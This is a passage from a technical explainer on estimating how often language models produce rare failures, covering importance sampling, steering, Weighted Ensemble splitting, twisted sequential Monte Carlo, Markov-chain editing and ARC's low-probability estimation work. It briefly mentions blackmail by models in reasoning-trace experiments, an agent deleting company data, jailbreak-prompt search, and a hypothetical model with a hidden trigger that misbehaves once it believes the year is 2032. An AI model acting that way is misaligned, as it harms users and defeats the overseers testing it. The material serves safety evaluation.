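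| "a", "the", "king", in that order | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in that order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 |

Training takes about the same time however rare the event is, so it made the whole procedure about 60 times slower than counting for the common event in the first row. The two methods are equally fast at a probability somewhere below 10⁻⁴. Allowing the words in any order also made the problem harder, because the proposal then has to cover every order. Real failures usually have many more variants than that.

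The method also worked less well on Gemma-2, the larger model. For single tokens in the 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ probability range and ten-token continuations, it needed about four times as many samples as on GPT-2 Small, and training took 45 minutes per event instead of under four. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary may be part of the reason. Results from two small models don't show how the method would perform on a current commercial model.

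They also tried simpler proposals that shifted the activations or the final scores by a fixed amount, trained in the same way. These did worse on the 50-token events, which suggests that the extra freedom of changing the weights helps. In another test, they trained one proposal to produce the word "connect" and used it for related events. The error grew both when they accepted alternative words and when they required additional ones. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment with toxic stories, a proposal made for one definition of the failure worked poorly for another.

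### Choosing between the two methods

No published test compares the methods directly. Yang and colleagues left steering out of their experiments because it needs examples of the behaviour and some initial failures, and finding those at a rate of one in a hundred million is already a rare-event problem.

| | Angell and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Read and change activations | Compute gradients and train changes to the weights |
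| Needed at the start | Contrasting examples, and some failures in the pilot sample | A differentiable surrogate |
| Preparation | One proposal for a whole set of prompts | Separate training for each event |
| Failures tested | Harmful replies, sycophancy and hallucination, as marked by a model | Given tokens, and profanity as scored by a word-based classifier |
| Lowest rate checked against a reference | About 10⁻⁴ | About 10⁻⁹ |

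Both methods also require the exact probability of each sampled reply under the target model and the proposal, so in practice they require access to the weights. Angell and colleagues suggest that later work might build proposals using only prefill and output token probabilities.

For the dose, a surrogate is easy to write because it can reward the probability of the dangerous numbers, but the investigator can usually calculate that probability directly, as in the previous section, and doesn't need a trained proposal. A surrogate is more useful for failures that the list of numbers leaves out. For example, it could reward any mention of an unusually large quantity, and the pharmacist would then decide which of the resulting replies are dangerous.

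A surrogate is harder to find for an assistant that talks a patient out of treatment by exaggerating side effects. Steering looks more promising there, because an investigator can write or collect examples of exaggerated and balanced advice without knowing how often the target model gives either. Published results suggest that steering could work if the failure happens once in a thousand conversations, though Liu and colleagues' results are a reason to check the estimate against a plain count. Nobody has checked the method on judged failures as rare as one in a million.

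### Long replies and hidden reasoning

Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. They explain that the method extends to reasoning models if the weight includes every token of the reasoning as well as the answer, even when the judge reads only the answer. For conversations with several turns, they propose simulating the user. The simulated user's messages have the same probability under the target model and the proposal, so they cancel out of the weight.

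The formulas remain correct for long outputs, but the weights can become useless. A weight is a product of one ratio per token, and if the ratios vary independently, each token multiplies 1 + c² in the variance formula by another factor. In the dose case, 1 + c² was 5 for a reply of 60 tokens. For 600 tokens with the same variation per token, it would be 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million. The investigator would then need about 3 billion samples for a 10% error, 65 times as many as counting would need.

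Yang and colleagues saw no such collapse between 10 and 50 tokens, perhaps because their penalty applies at every token. However, reasoning traces can run to thousands of tokens. Switching back to the target model after the opening would keep the weights from becoming too uneven, but this only helps if the failure is decided that early. If a trace could go wrong at any point, the proposal has to change the probabilities throughout, and each change makes the weights less even.

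## Splitting, sequential Monte Carlo and Markov chain methods

Splitting samples every token from the target model under its normal settings, so it avoids the extreme weights that long replies cause in importance sampling. The software pauses the runs partway through, copies those that seem closest to the failure, and reduces the weight of each copy to compensate. Runs then reach a rare failure through several stages, each fairly likely for a run that has reached the previous one.

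### Dividing a failure into stages

Let E₁, E₂, …, E_m be a series of events in which each contains the next and the last is the failure F. A run can't reach one stage without passing through the earlier ones, so the definition of conditional probability gives

P(F) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × … × P(E_m | E_{m−1})

In the original dose case, nearly all the improbability of the dangerous answer comes from a single token, so the case doesn't divide this way. Suppose instead that the assistant reaches the dangerous dose through a series of mistakes. It leaves out its usual advice to check the leaflet, calls the medicine very mild, recommends more than the normal dose, treats the daily maximum as a single dose, and then doubles it. Each mistake has probability 0.1 given the previous ones. After all five, the model states a dangerous number with probability 0.2. The failure rate is 0.1⁵ × 0.2, or 2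 × 10⁻⁶, as before.

The investigator starts N runs and records the fraction that make the first mistake. The software copies the runs that made the mistake until there are N again, drops the others, and continues each copy with its own random draws. It repeats this at every stage and multiplies the fractions to estimate the probability of failure.

With N independent runs, the relative variance of a fraction with true value p is (1 − p)/(Np). This is 9/N for a stage at 0.1 and 4/N for a stage at 0.2. When the errors are small, the relative variances of the factors in a product add up:

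relative variance ≈ (5 × 9 + 4)/N = 49/N

Achieving a relative error of 10% therefore takes about 4,900 runs per stage, or 29,400 in all. Many of these runs cover only part of a reply. The table shows how the number of stages affects the total.

| Stages | Probability of each | Runs per stage | Runs in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (counting) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 50 million | 50 million |
| 2 | 0.0014 | 141,000 | 282,000 |
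| 3 | 0.013 | 23,500 | 71,000 |
| 6 | 0.1 five times, then 0.2 | 4,900 | 29,400 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 1,900 | 37,000 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few stages, so the investigator doesn't need to find the best division.

These figures assume that all runs at a given stage are equally likely to fail later. In practice their chances differ, and copies of the same run share its history. About 490 of the 4,900 runs survive the first stage. If only one in a hundred of those has any real chance of failing later, the estimate depends on about five runs, and its error is about 45% no matter how many copies the software makes.

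The stages must also cover every route to the failure. If the assistant sometimes gives a dangerous dose without first calling the medicine mild, the product leaves those cases out. A numerical score solves this problem when failure means scoring above a threshold, because any reply that scores above 8 also scores above 7. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe adaptive multilevel splitting, which picks each threshold from the scores of the current samples, for example so that the top tenth pass. Copies of a finished sample are identical, so the method has to alter each copy at random without letting its score fall below the threshold. Parulekar and Liu apply it to a network's activations instead of its text. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also uses adaptive thresholds, to study models whose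 internals the investigator can't see.

### Weighted Ensemble

Copying unfinished replies is simpler, since the copies diverge as soon as the model continues them. Liu and colleagues do this with Weighted Ensemble, a method that researchers first developed in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. Their version for language models, published in October 2026, works as follows:

1. Start N empty replies, each with a weight of 1/N.
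2. Have the target model extend each one by a fixed number of tokens. The weights stay the same.
3. Sort the partial replies into groups that seem to have similar chances of ending in failure, and add up the weight in each group.
4. Give every occupied group roughly the same number of places, and at least one. Fill each place with a copy of a reply drawn from the group, with chances in proportion to weight. Divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
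5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the replies are complete. The estimate is the total weight of those that the judge marks as failures.

Suppose there are eight partial replies, each with a weight of 0.125. Six look ordinary and two have begun to exaggerate how safe the medicine is. Resampling keeps four copies from each group. The ordinary group's total weight stays at 0.75, so each of its copies has a weight of 0.1875. The worrying group's total stays at 0.25, so each of its copies has a weight of 0.0625. Half of the computation now goes to the worrying group, which has a quarter of the probability. After several rounds, the most worrying group may hold hundreds of replies, each with a weight of a millionth or less, and a failure among them adds only its own weight to the estimate.

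The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, even a useless one. To see why, let ψ be the probability that a partial reply will end in failure if the model continues it normally. Multiply each reply's weight by its ψ and add up the results. At the start, every reply is empty and has ψ = p, the failure rate, so the sum is p. Extending a reply may raise or lower its ψ, but the average over the possible extensions equals the value before. Copying doesn't change the average either. In a group with total weight W and n places, a reply of weight w fills each place with probability w/W, and each copy carries W/n. The expected weight of its copies is

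n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w

At the end, ψ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the estimate, and its average is still p.

The grouping does affect the error. For large N, Liu and colleagues show that each checkpoint (each pause for regrouping) contributes to the variance in proportion to

Σ (π²/α) × (U + V), over all groups

Here π is the probability that the target model's reply falls in the group at that point, and α is the fraction of places the group gets. V is the variance of ψ within the group, and U is the variance that the next stretch of text will add, averaged over the group. Good groups collect replies with similar values of ψ, which keeps V low. They also separate out the replies whose outcome is still uncertain, so that these can get more places.

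A poor grouping can make the estimate miss part of the failure rate, as under-coverage does. Suppose that half of the failures in the dose case start from openings that look ordinary. With 4,900 replies and four groups, the ordinary group gets 1,225 replies and has nearly all of the weight. The chance that at least one of them fails is only about 0.1%, so the estimate will usually be half the true rate. If one fails, it adds about 8 × 10⁻⁴ to the estimate, which is 400 times the true rate.

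### What internal representations add

Liu and colleagues use a standard clustering algorithm to group early partial replies with similar hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes while reading the text. Other researchers had found that these states can help predict whether the finished reply will be safe. The judge's score is less useful this early because it measures how harmful the text already is, and after ten tokens most replies that will turn out harmful still look harmless. At a later checkpoint, the software switches to grouping by the judge's score. Neither grouping method requires any training.

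Liu and colleagues' main test used the same small story-writing model, toxic-story failure and 14,336 samples per run as their test of steering. The efficiency column gives the variance of counting divided by each method's variance, so a value of 2 means that counting needs twice as many replies for the same precision. Liu and colleagues report this figure only for Weighted Ensemble, but the values in the last two rows are calculated from the standard deviations they report.

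| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Runs returning zero | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 states averaged over tokens, then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Layer 3 and final-layer states of the latest token, then score | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.07 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Layer 3 state of the latest token, then score | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8% | 1.01 |
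| Score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| Activation steering | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% | 0.62 |

Hidden states clearly help, since grouping by score alone did worse than counting, but the gain is small. Even at an efficiency of 2.16, reaching a 10% error would take about 3.7 million stories, compared with 8.1 million for counting. As with steering, the method's more useful advantage over a count of this size is that it almost always finds some failures.

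Liu and colleagues also rank the methods by how far the average estimate lies from a reference rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The second row is only 1% off, but given its standard deviation, the average of 40 runs has a standard error of about 26% of the rate. The reference rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 13 toxic stories among about a million. The differences in the averages could easily be due to chance, so the standard deviations are a better basis for comparing the methods.

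The second test used the three categories of harmful request on which steering did badly. The table shows how far the average of five runs was from the reference rate, and the last column gives the standard error of a simple count of the same 5,120 replies.

| Category | Failure rate | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Weighted Ensemble, score only | Weighted Ensemble, hidden states then score | Counting |
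|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 54% | 32% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 79% | 46% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 100% | 61% | 26% | 28% |

Weighted Ensemble with hidden states was the most accurate of the specialised methods and took less time than the methods that need training. But counting would probably have done better in the two common categories and about as well in the third. These failures are too frequent to show what the method can do, and nobody has published results for it on a failure rarer than about one in 100,000.

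Weighted Ensemble handled changes in the definition of failure much better than the other methods. When Liu and colleagues reused samples at lower toxicity thresholds, the version in the first row of the toxicity table had an error of 1.2% at the lowest threshold, compared with 58% for steering and 61% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Because the target model generated every token, the samples were never confined to one kind of toxic story. If the pharmacist widens the definition of a dangerous dose, the investigator can therefore have the existing replies rejudged instead of generating new ones.

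Reading the hidden states requires access to the model's internals. Grouping by score requires only a way to restart unfinished replies.

### Steering each token with a learned forecast

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo decides which openings to continue, as Weighted Ensemble does, but it also influences the choice of the next word. Sequential Monte Carlo methods extend a population of partial samples, weight them, and redraw the population in proportion to the weights. A twist is a function that estimates, from the text so far, how likely the reply is to end in failure. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to learn twists for language models when only the finished reply can be scored.

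At each step, the software draws the next token from a proposal q that favours tokens with a high forecast. It then multiplies the reply's weight by

[p(yₜ | earlier tokens) / q(yₜ | earlier tokens)] × [ψ̂(text with yₜ) / ψ̂(text before yₜ)]

The first ratio is the usual correction for importance sampling. The second gives more weight to replies whose forecast, ψ̂, has risen. The software sets ψ̂ to 1 for the empty reply and to the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, for a finished reply. If it redraws the population after every token, it estimates the failure rate by multiplying together the average weight factor from each step. Errors in the forecast cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased even when the forecast is poor.

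Suppose the next word is "one" with probability 0.99 or "eight" with probability 0.01. The reply then fails one time in a million after "one" and one time in 10,000 after "eight". The failure rate is 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and about half of it comes from replies with "eight". A proposal based on a perfect forecast would therefore choose "eight" about half the time instead of 1% of the time. If the forecast were also perfect at every later word, every sampled reply would fail and the estimate would have no error.

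*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that the best twist is the expected final score given the text so far. For a yes-or-no failure, this is the ψ used above to explain Weighted Ensemble. Computing it is generally infeasible, so researchers have to design or learn an approximation. Yang and colleagues point out that its value before the first token is the failure rate, the quantity being estimated.

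Zhao and colleagues learn the twist by contrast, using replies that reach the target as positive examples and ordinary replies as negative ones. A failure that happens once in a million replies provides almost no positive examples. Fan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, avoid the same difficulty in molecular simulations by starting from the rare state and reading the paths backwards. This requires a process that is statistically the same in both directions, so it does not apply to a language model, which only adds tokens at the end.

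Using levels is another way around the shortage of examples. The investigator first trains the twist on a milder failure that is common enough to supply them, then uses the resulting sampler to find examples of a more serious failure, and so on. Four of the five Weighted Ensemble researchers published an adaptive multilevel form of twisted sequential Monte Carlo in August 2026. The comparisons above use Zhao and colleagues' original form, so its poor results may not apply to the newer one.

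Yang and colleagues tested a simpler variant that needs no failures for training. For each opening, it generated 20 two-token continuations and used the average log-probability of the target word as the forecast. On ten words with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, it was on average 0.87 times as efficient as counting. Repeated redrawing filled the population with copies of a few high-scoring openings, so the method lost most of the other ways the word could appear.

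### Editing whole replies

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start from a finished reply and change it repeatedly. The resulting series of replies is a Markov chain, meaning that each one depends only on the one before. The chain samples from a tilted version of the target model, which favours replies with a high score φ:

p_b(y) = p(y) × e^{bφ(y)} / Z(b)

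The bias b sets the strength of the tilt, and Z(b) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With b = 1, a reply that scores 10 becomes about 22,000 times more common relative to one that scores 0. With b = 0, the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities.

At each step, the software cuts the current reply at a random point, throws away the rest and has the target model write a new ending. It accepts the new reply with probability

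min(1, e^{b[φ(new) − φ(old)]})

with an adjustment if the length has changed. Otherwise it keeps the old one. The model's own probabilities cancel out because the model wrote the new ending, so the software needs only the text and its score.

In an example from the slides for Dorman and colleagues' July 2026 ICML talk, the score measures how hard a text is to read. The chain moves from "The sky is blue and cloudy. What day is it?", which scores −3.86, to "The sky is blue, radiant and dazzling.", which scores 2.26. The software accepts this change automatically because the score rises. The next proposal replaces "dazzling" with "cloudy" and scores 0.91, which gives it an 87% chance of acceptance. After a random draw, the software rejects it, and the chain keeps "dazzling".

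The software runs several chains side by side and raises the bias in steps, so that each tilted distribution starts near the one before. It then pools the samples from all the biases and gives each sample a weight proportional to

1 / Σₖ [nₖ e^{bₖφ(y)} / Z(bₖ)]

where nₖ is the number of samples taken at bias bₖ. The constants Z are unknown, but each is an average that the pooled samples can estimate, so the software solves for all of them together. This works if neighbouring biases produce some replies with similar scores. The overlap fixes their relative scale, and the unbiased samples at one end tie the whole series to the target model's real probabilities.

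Dorman and colleagues tried this on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The readability score rises with the length of words and sentences, so a high score counts as a failure for this model. They compared about 8 million edited stories with 4.2 million ordinary ones, which took a similar number of tokens because each edit rewrites only half a story on average. The edited stories gave estimates for scores far above any in the ordinary sample. They also revealed an odd failure in which the model repeats a syllable dozens of times, producing one very long word.

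The slides claim estimates as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from roughly a million samples, an improvement of 10⁸ over ordinary sampling. The factor appears to come from comparing 10⁻¹⁴ with 10⁻⁶, the probability of an event that would occur about once in a million ordinary samples. It therefore reflects how small the estimated probabilities were more than how accurate they were. No independent reference exists for probabilities that low. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their chains, some estimates at the extremes changed by nearly their full value. They think these estimates are probably still of the right order of magnitude.

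Yang and colleagues tested the method on five of their single-token events, using ten-token continuations from GPT-2 Small. The score was their usual surrogate, the token's average log-probability. The chains evaluated 128,000 continuations per event, with a computing budget 1.38 times that of Iterative Unalignment.

| Token | Verified probability | Markov chain estimate | Iterative Unalignment |
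|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The chains never produced any of the three tokens with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reaching isolated kinds of reply through local edits. Stronger biases might also have produced more of these tokens. Yang and colleagues used the same biases for every event, and at the strongest, 1, an opening that makes the token twice as likely at every position becomes only twice as common. The tilt therefore raised the frequency of "mere" by a factor of 1.7 and that of "atten" by about 6.

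A deeper problem is that the score is higher for text in which the token would be likely, but the model still has to draw the token. This problem doesn't arise for readability, because each longer word raises the score a little and the chain can build on it. Dorman and colleagues say that properties absent from most replies need a smoothly varying substitute score. If the score is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the chain accepts every change from one harmless reply to another, so it is no more likely than ordinary sampling to find the first failure.

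### Which failures have stages

Splitting suits failures that develop over many tokens and leave signs along the way. An assistant that talks a patient out of treatment may first dwell on side effects, then question the diagnosis, and finally advise stopping the medicine. An agent that deletes a company's data has to gain permission before it can issue the command, so the investigator can use gaining permission as a stage even though the deletion itself is a yes-or-no event. Splitting may also work well on hidden reasoning, since the software could copy a trace just after a sentence in which the model makes a plan. Such sentences strongly affected the outcome in Macar and colleagues' blackmail experiments.

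A failure that depends on a single abrupt token is the worst case for splitting. In the original dose case, every opening has about the same chance, 2 × 10⁻⁶, of leading to the dangerous number, so there is no reason to favor any of them, and copying can only add error. For example, if one group of openings holds 99% of the probability and another holds 1%, and each gets half of the places, the variance formula gives almost twice the variance of counting.

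When the abrupt token comes after a gradual build-up, the investigator can use splitting for the build-up and read the token's probability directly. Suppose the assistant makes three mistakes, each with probability 0.1, and then states the dangerous number with probability 0.002. With N runs per stage, splitting alone has a relative variance of (3 × 9 + 499)/N, so it needs 52,600 runs per stage to reach a 10% relative error. If the software instead records the probability of the dangerous number in each run that reaches the last stage, and this probability is similar across those runs, the 499 term drops out and 2,700 runs per stage are enough.

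To get a first indication of which approach to use, the investigator can regenerate the ending of the recorded reply a few hundred times from each sentence, as Macar and colleagues did with traces, and see where failures start to appear. If the failure rate climbs over several sentences, the failure probably has stages. If it stays at zero until just before the dangerous number and then jumps, it is better to score that number exactly. This tests only the route the recorded reply took, and other failing replies may reach the same dose by a different route.

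## Estimating failures that depend on rare inputs

The methods in the last two sections keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often randomly sampled replies fail. Variation in the prompts can matter just as much. Suppose the dose assistant uses greedy decoding. Apart from rounding differences, each prompt then has only one reply, so it produces a dangerous dose either every time or never. Rerunning the incident prompt would confirm the failure but not show how often other prompts fail. If the failure rate across the 50 million monthly prompts is 2 × 10⁻⁶, about 100 of them fail, and the investigator has to estimate that number without running all 50 million.

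Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the first formal statement of this problem for language models. They did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation. Their definition uses a distribution D of inputs, a model M that gives one output for each input, and a rule C that returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The quantity to estimate is

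μ = P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

A program must be able to draw inputs from D, and some methods also need the exact probability of each input. A program must also be able to apply the rule C, but the rule can be elaborate. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests defining "the model writes buggy code" as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. The definition also covers randomly sampled replies, because the random numbers that determine the reply can count as part of the input (Hilton 2025, *Low probability estimation*).

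### A simple test bed

Wu and Hilton used very small language models with one, two and four layers. A "failure" meant that the model's top choice for the next token was a particular chosen token. They drew inputs from eight distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, random English words, random pieces of Python code ending in a colon, and the words "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals. They drew each token independently of the others, so most inputs were gibberish.

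The 256 target tokens chosen for each distribution had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Their true probabilities came from running the models on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion. Each estimation method could use about as much computation as 2¹⁶ runs, or 65,536. For a token with a probability of 10⁻⁷, that many random inputs have a 0.7% chance of producing the token even once, so counting would almost always return zero.

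### Searching for the inputs

Two of the four methods use importance sampling, with a proposal that favours inputs likely to produce the target token.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes how often each token appears at each position. It uses the gradient of the target's logit, which gives a rough linear estimate of how much that logit would rise if a different token stood at position i. Averaging this over many inputs gives a score sᵢ for each possible token, and the new probability is

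qᵢ(token) ∝ pᵢ(token) × exp(sᵢ(token) / T)

where pᵢ is the original probability and T controls how strongly the scores count.

In an invented example, each input has ten positions, tokens A and B are equally likely at each, and the failure occurs only when all ten are A, which happens once in 1,024 inputs. If A scores 2 points higher than B and T is 1, the proposal picks A 88% of the time at each position, and 28% of its inputs cause the failure. Weighting each of those inputs by about 0.0035 brings the estimate back to 1 in 1,024.

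This method fails when the effect of a token depends on the tokens around it. ARC gives the example of a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens match. No single token raises the logit on average, so the scores can't guide the search.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) avoids the problem by scoring the whole input:

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(Mₜ(x) / T)

Here Mₜ(x) is the target's logit after input x. Dorman and colleagues' tilted distribution for replies has the same form, and MHIS likewise uses a Markov chain to sample from q. At each step, MHIS picks a random position in the input and uses the gradient to propose a promising replacement token. Wu and Hilton adapted this step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that get around a model's safety training. An attacker needs only one such prompt, but an estimate suffers from under-coverage if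 the chain misses some kinds of triggering input.

### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods run the model on random inputs, fit a distribution to its activations or its logits, and use that distribution to estimate the probability of the failure. They don't search for an input that triggers it.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), which Wu and Hilton included as a simple baseline, records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input. It fits a normal distribution to these gaps and calculates the probability that the gap is zero or less. If the mean gap is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is five standard deviations below the mean, and the estimated probability of failure is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. A standard deviation of 2.2 would make the estimate nearly ten times as large. Small errors in the fit can therefore change the estimate greatly, and Hilton says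 that a normal curve fitted to the bulk of the data did not capture the tails.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the model's last hidden state, from which the logits are computed. It splits each hidden state into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder, so that the two are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines the first part from every input with the remainder from every input, and calculates the fraction of combinations that would give the target token the highest logit. 65,536 inputs yield about 4.3 billion combinations, and QLD uses sorting to avoid checking them one at a time.

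Suppose a failure requires two internal conditions, each of which holds for one input in 1,000. Among 10,000 random inputs, each condition will hold about ten times, but the two will probably never hold together. Recombining the parts gives about 100 failures among 100 million combinations, or one in a million. This estimate is correct if the conditions are independent, but QLD only makes the two parts uncorrelated. Uncorrelated parts can still reach their extremes together more often than independent parts would, which makes the estimate too low, or less often, which makes it too high.

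### Which methods did best

Both search methods beat QLD in Wu and Hilton's tests. QLD beat GLD, which did barely better than giving the same constant for every token. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models but worse on the larger ones. ARC suggests this is because larger models are harder to approximate with a linear function. Accuracy varied a lot between the eight distributions.

An investigator can't take this ranking at face value. The methods often returned zero, which the scoring rule could penalize infinitely, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody knows the true probabilities in a real case. They scored uncorrected estimates on the same benchmark with a rule that can handle zeros. The search methods often returned zero on the rarest tokens, while QLD gave usable estimates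 that tended to be too high, especially for those tokens.

Yang and colleagues report that *Optimizing importance sampling methods for rare output estimation in language models* (Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) has since made the computation more efficient in the same setting. A faster search covers more inputs with the same compute, but importance sampling still gives an estimate of zero if it never finds an input that triggers the failure.

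### When search can't find the trigger

Despite the results, ARC is more interested in extrapolation than in search because some triggers may be impossible to find. Its example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard function that scrambles any text into 256 bits. Finding a text with a particular hash is computationally infeasible because changing one letter changes the whole hash unpredictably, so a search never gets closer. An importance-sampling estimate would therefore stay at zero. The probability of a particular hash is still easy to estimate, because treating the output as 256 fair coin tosses gives 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

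Hilton gives a less artificial example, a model that behaves normally until its input contains convincing evidence that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect that other details don't fit. Hilton suggests randomising the details that the testers can't get right, such as the president's name, so that at least a few of the possible inputs would be convincing. The testers might never draw one of those inputs, but they might find three neurons in the model that each respond to a different clue about the year, and see that the model would misbehave if all three were active at once. If each neuron is active on one input in 1,000, independently of the others, the probability that all three are active is 10⁻⁹.

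The hash example shows that search can fail where another kind of estimate succeeds. It is weaker evidence that looking inside a trained model will work, because the easy estimate relies on knowing that the hash function behaves like a random one. Hilton accepts a version of this objection. If someone has hidden a trigger in a model, there may be no efficient way to detect it, and the estimation method may need to be given the relevant structure.

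An investigator usually has an advantage over ARC's testers because the incident already provides one input that triggers the failure. MHIS could start its chain from that input instead of a random one. But the chain might then stay close to the incident prompt and miss unrelated triggers, so a low estimate would not be good evidence that the failure is rare.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu tried to keep QLD's ability to work without a triggering input while relying less on its recombination step. Their method applies adaptive multilevel splitting to the last hidden state:

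1. Run the model on random inputs and record the last hidden states. Rescale them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal spread.
2. Fit a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal curve, to each coordinate.
3. Score a hidden state by the target's logit minus the highest other logit. A score of zero or more is a failure.
4. Split in rounds until the threshold reaches zero, altering each copy in small random steps that favour typical hidden states.

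If a tenth of the hidden states pass in each round, nine rounds reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. In tuning, replacing the heavy-tailed distributions with normal ones made the loss about five times higher.

Whether the new method outperforms QLD depends on how errors are penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. An investigator who is mainly worried about underestimating the risk might therefore choose QLD, but a company could fairly object to a figure from a method with a known upward bias.

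Neither method is reliable enough to estimate the probability of a single failure. Parulekar and Liu report a spread of errors across tokens of between 0.6 and 3.1 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4 at best and over 1,000 at worst. Noise in the reference values is too small to explain this. Even at a probability of 10⁻⁹, where only about four of the 4.3 billion random inputs produce the token, the standard error is 48%. Some of the worst underestimates came from the hexadecimal inputs, where the fitted distribution had the wrong tails. Splitting also takes more computation than QLD, and the hidden states it reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

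### Estimates without any sampling

ARC has since turned to simpler networks, where it can prove results. Hilton describes a conjecture called the matching sampling principle: if random sampling can estimate a quantity, some method that works from the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. The method may need to be given information about structure that is hard to find.

An early test case was to estimate how often all the outputs of a one-layer network are positive at once when its inputs are random numbers. If the network had 30 independent outputs, each positive half the time, the probability would be 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, and could be calculated without running the network. Real outputs are correlated, so ARC's method takes them one at a time and updates a polynomial approximation of the probability density as it goes. Hilton reports that the method improves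 faster than sampling as the computing budget grows.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this to networks with several layers. According to Parulekar and Liu, the algorithms track summary statistics of the activations from layer to layer and can outperform sampling even on low-probability events. But these networks have random weights, and an estimate for a trained network has to take into account the structure that training creates. Hilton said in October 2025 that ARC had not shown the principle to hold for realistic language models.

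### Finding where the failures cluster

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies larger models and more natural inputs. The researchers turned nine school maths problems into templates with slots for names, objects and numbers. Each template has roughly 100,000 versions, all equally likely. A model fails on a version if the majority vote among its K attempts is wrong.

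The failures were concentrated in versions with particular numbers. In a problem about a juggler, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. In a problem about making coffee, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from versions with one specific number in the ratio of sugar to water. In those versions, the model often made an irrelevant conversion between cups and teaspoons.

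Kim and colleagues find these clusters with the cross-entropy method, which Angell and colleagues also adapted to choose their steered models. The software starts by sampling the values in each slot with equal probability. After each batch, it shifts each slot's probabilities towards the values that appeared in failures, weighting each failure to correct for the probabilities used to sample it. After ten rounds, it uses the resulting distribution as one component of a defensive mixture for importance sampling. These steps don't require access to the model's weights.

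The table shows how many times fewer questions the method needed than uniform sampling to get a confidence interval of the same width, with 10% of the original distribution mixed in.

| Model and template | 4 votes | 8 votes | 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 6 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 156 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, template 6 | 5.4 | 15.8 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, template 0 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 16.4 |
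| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, template 4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

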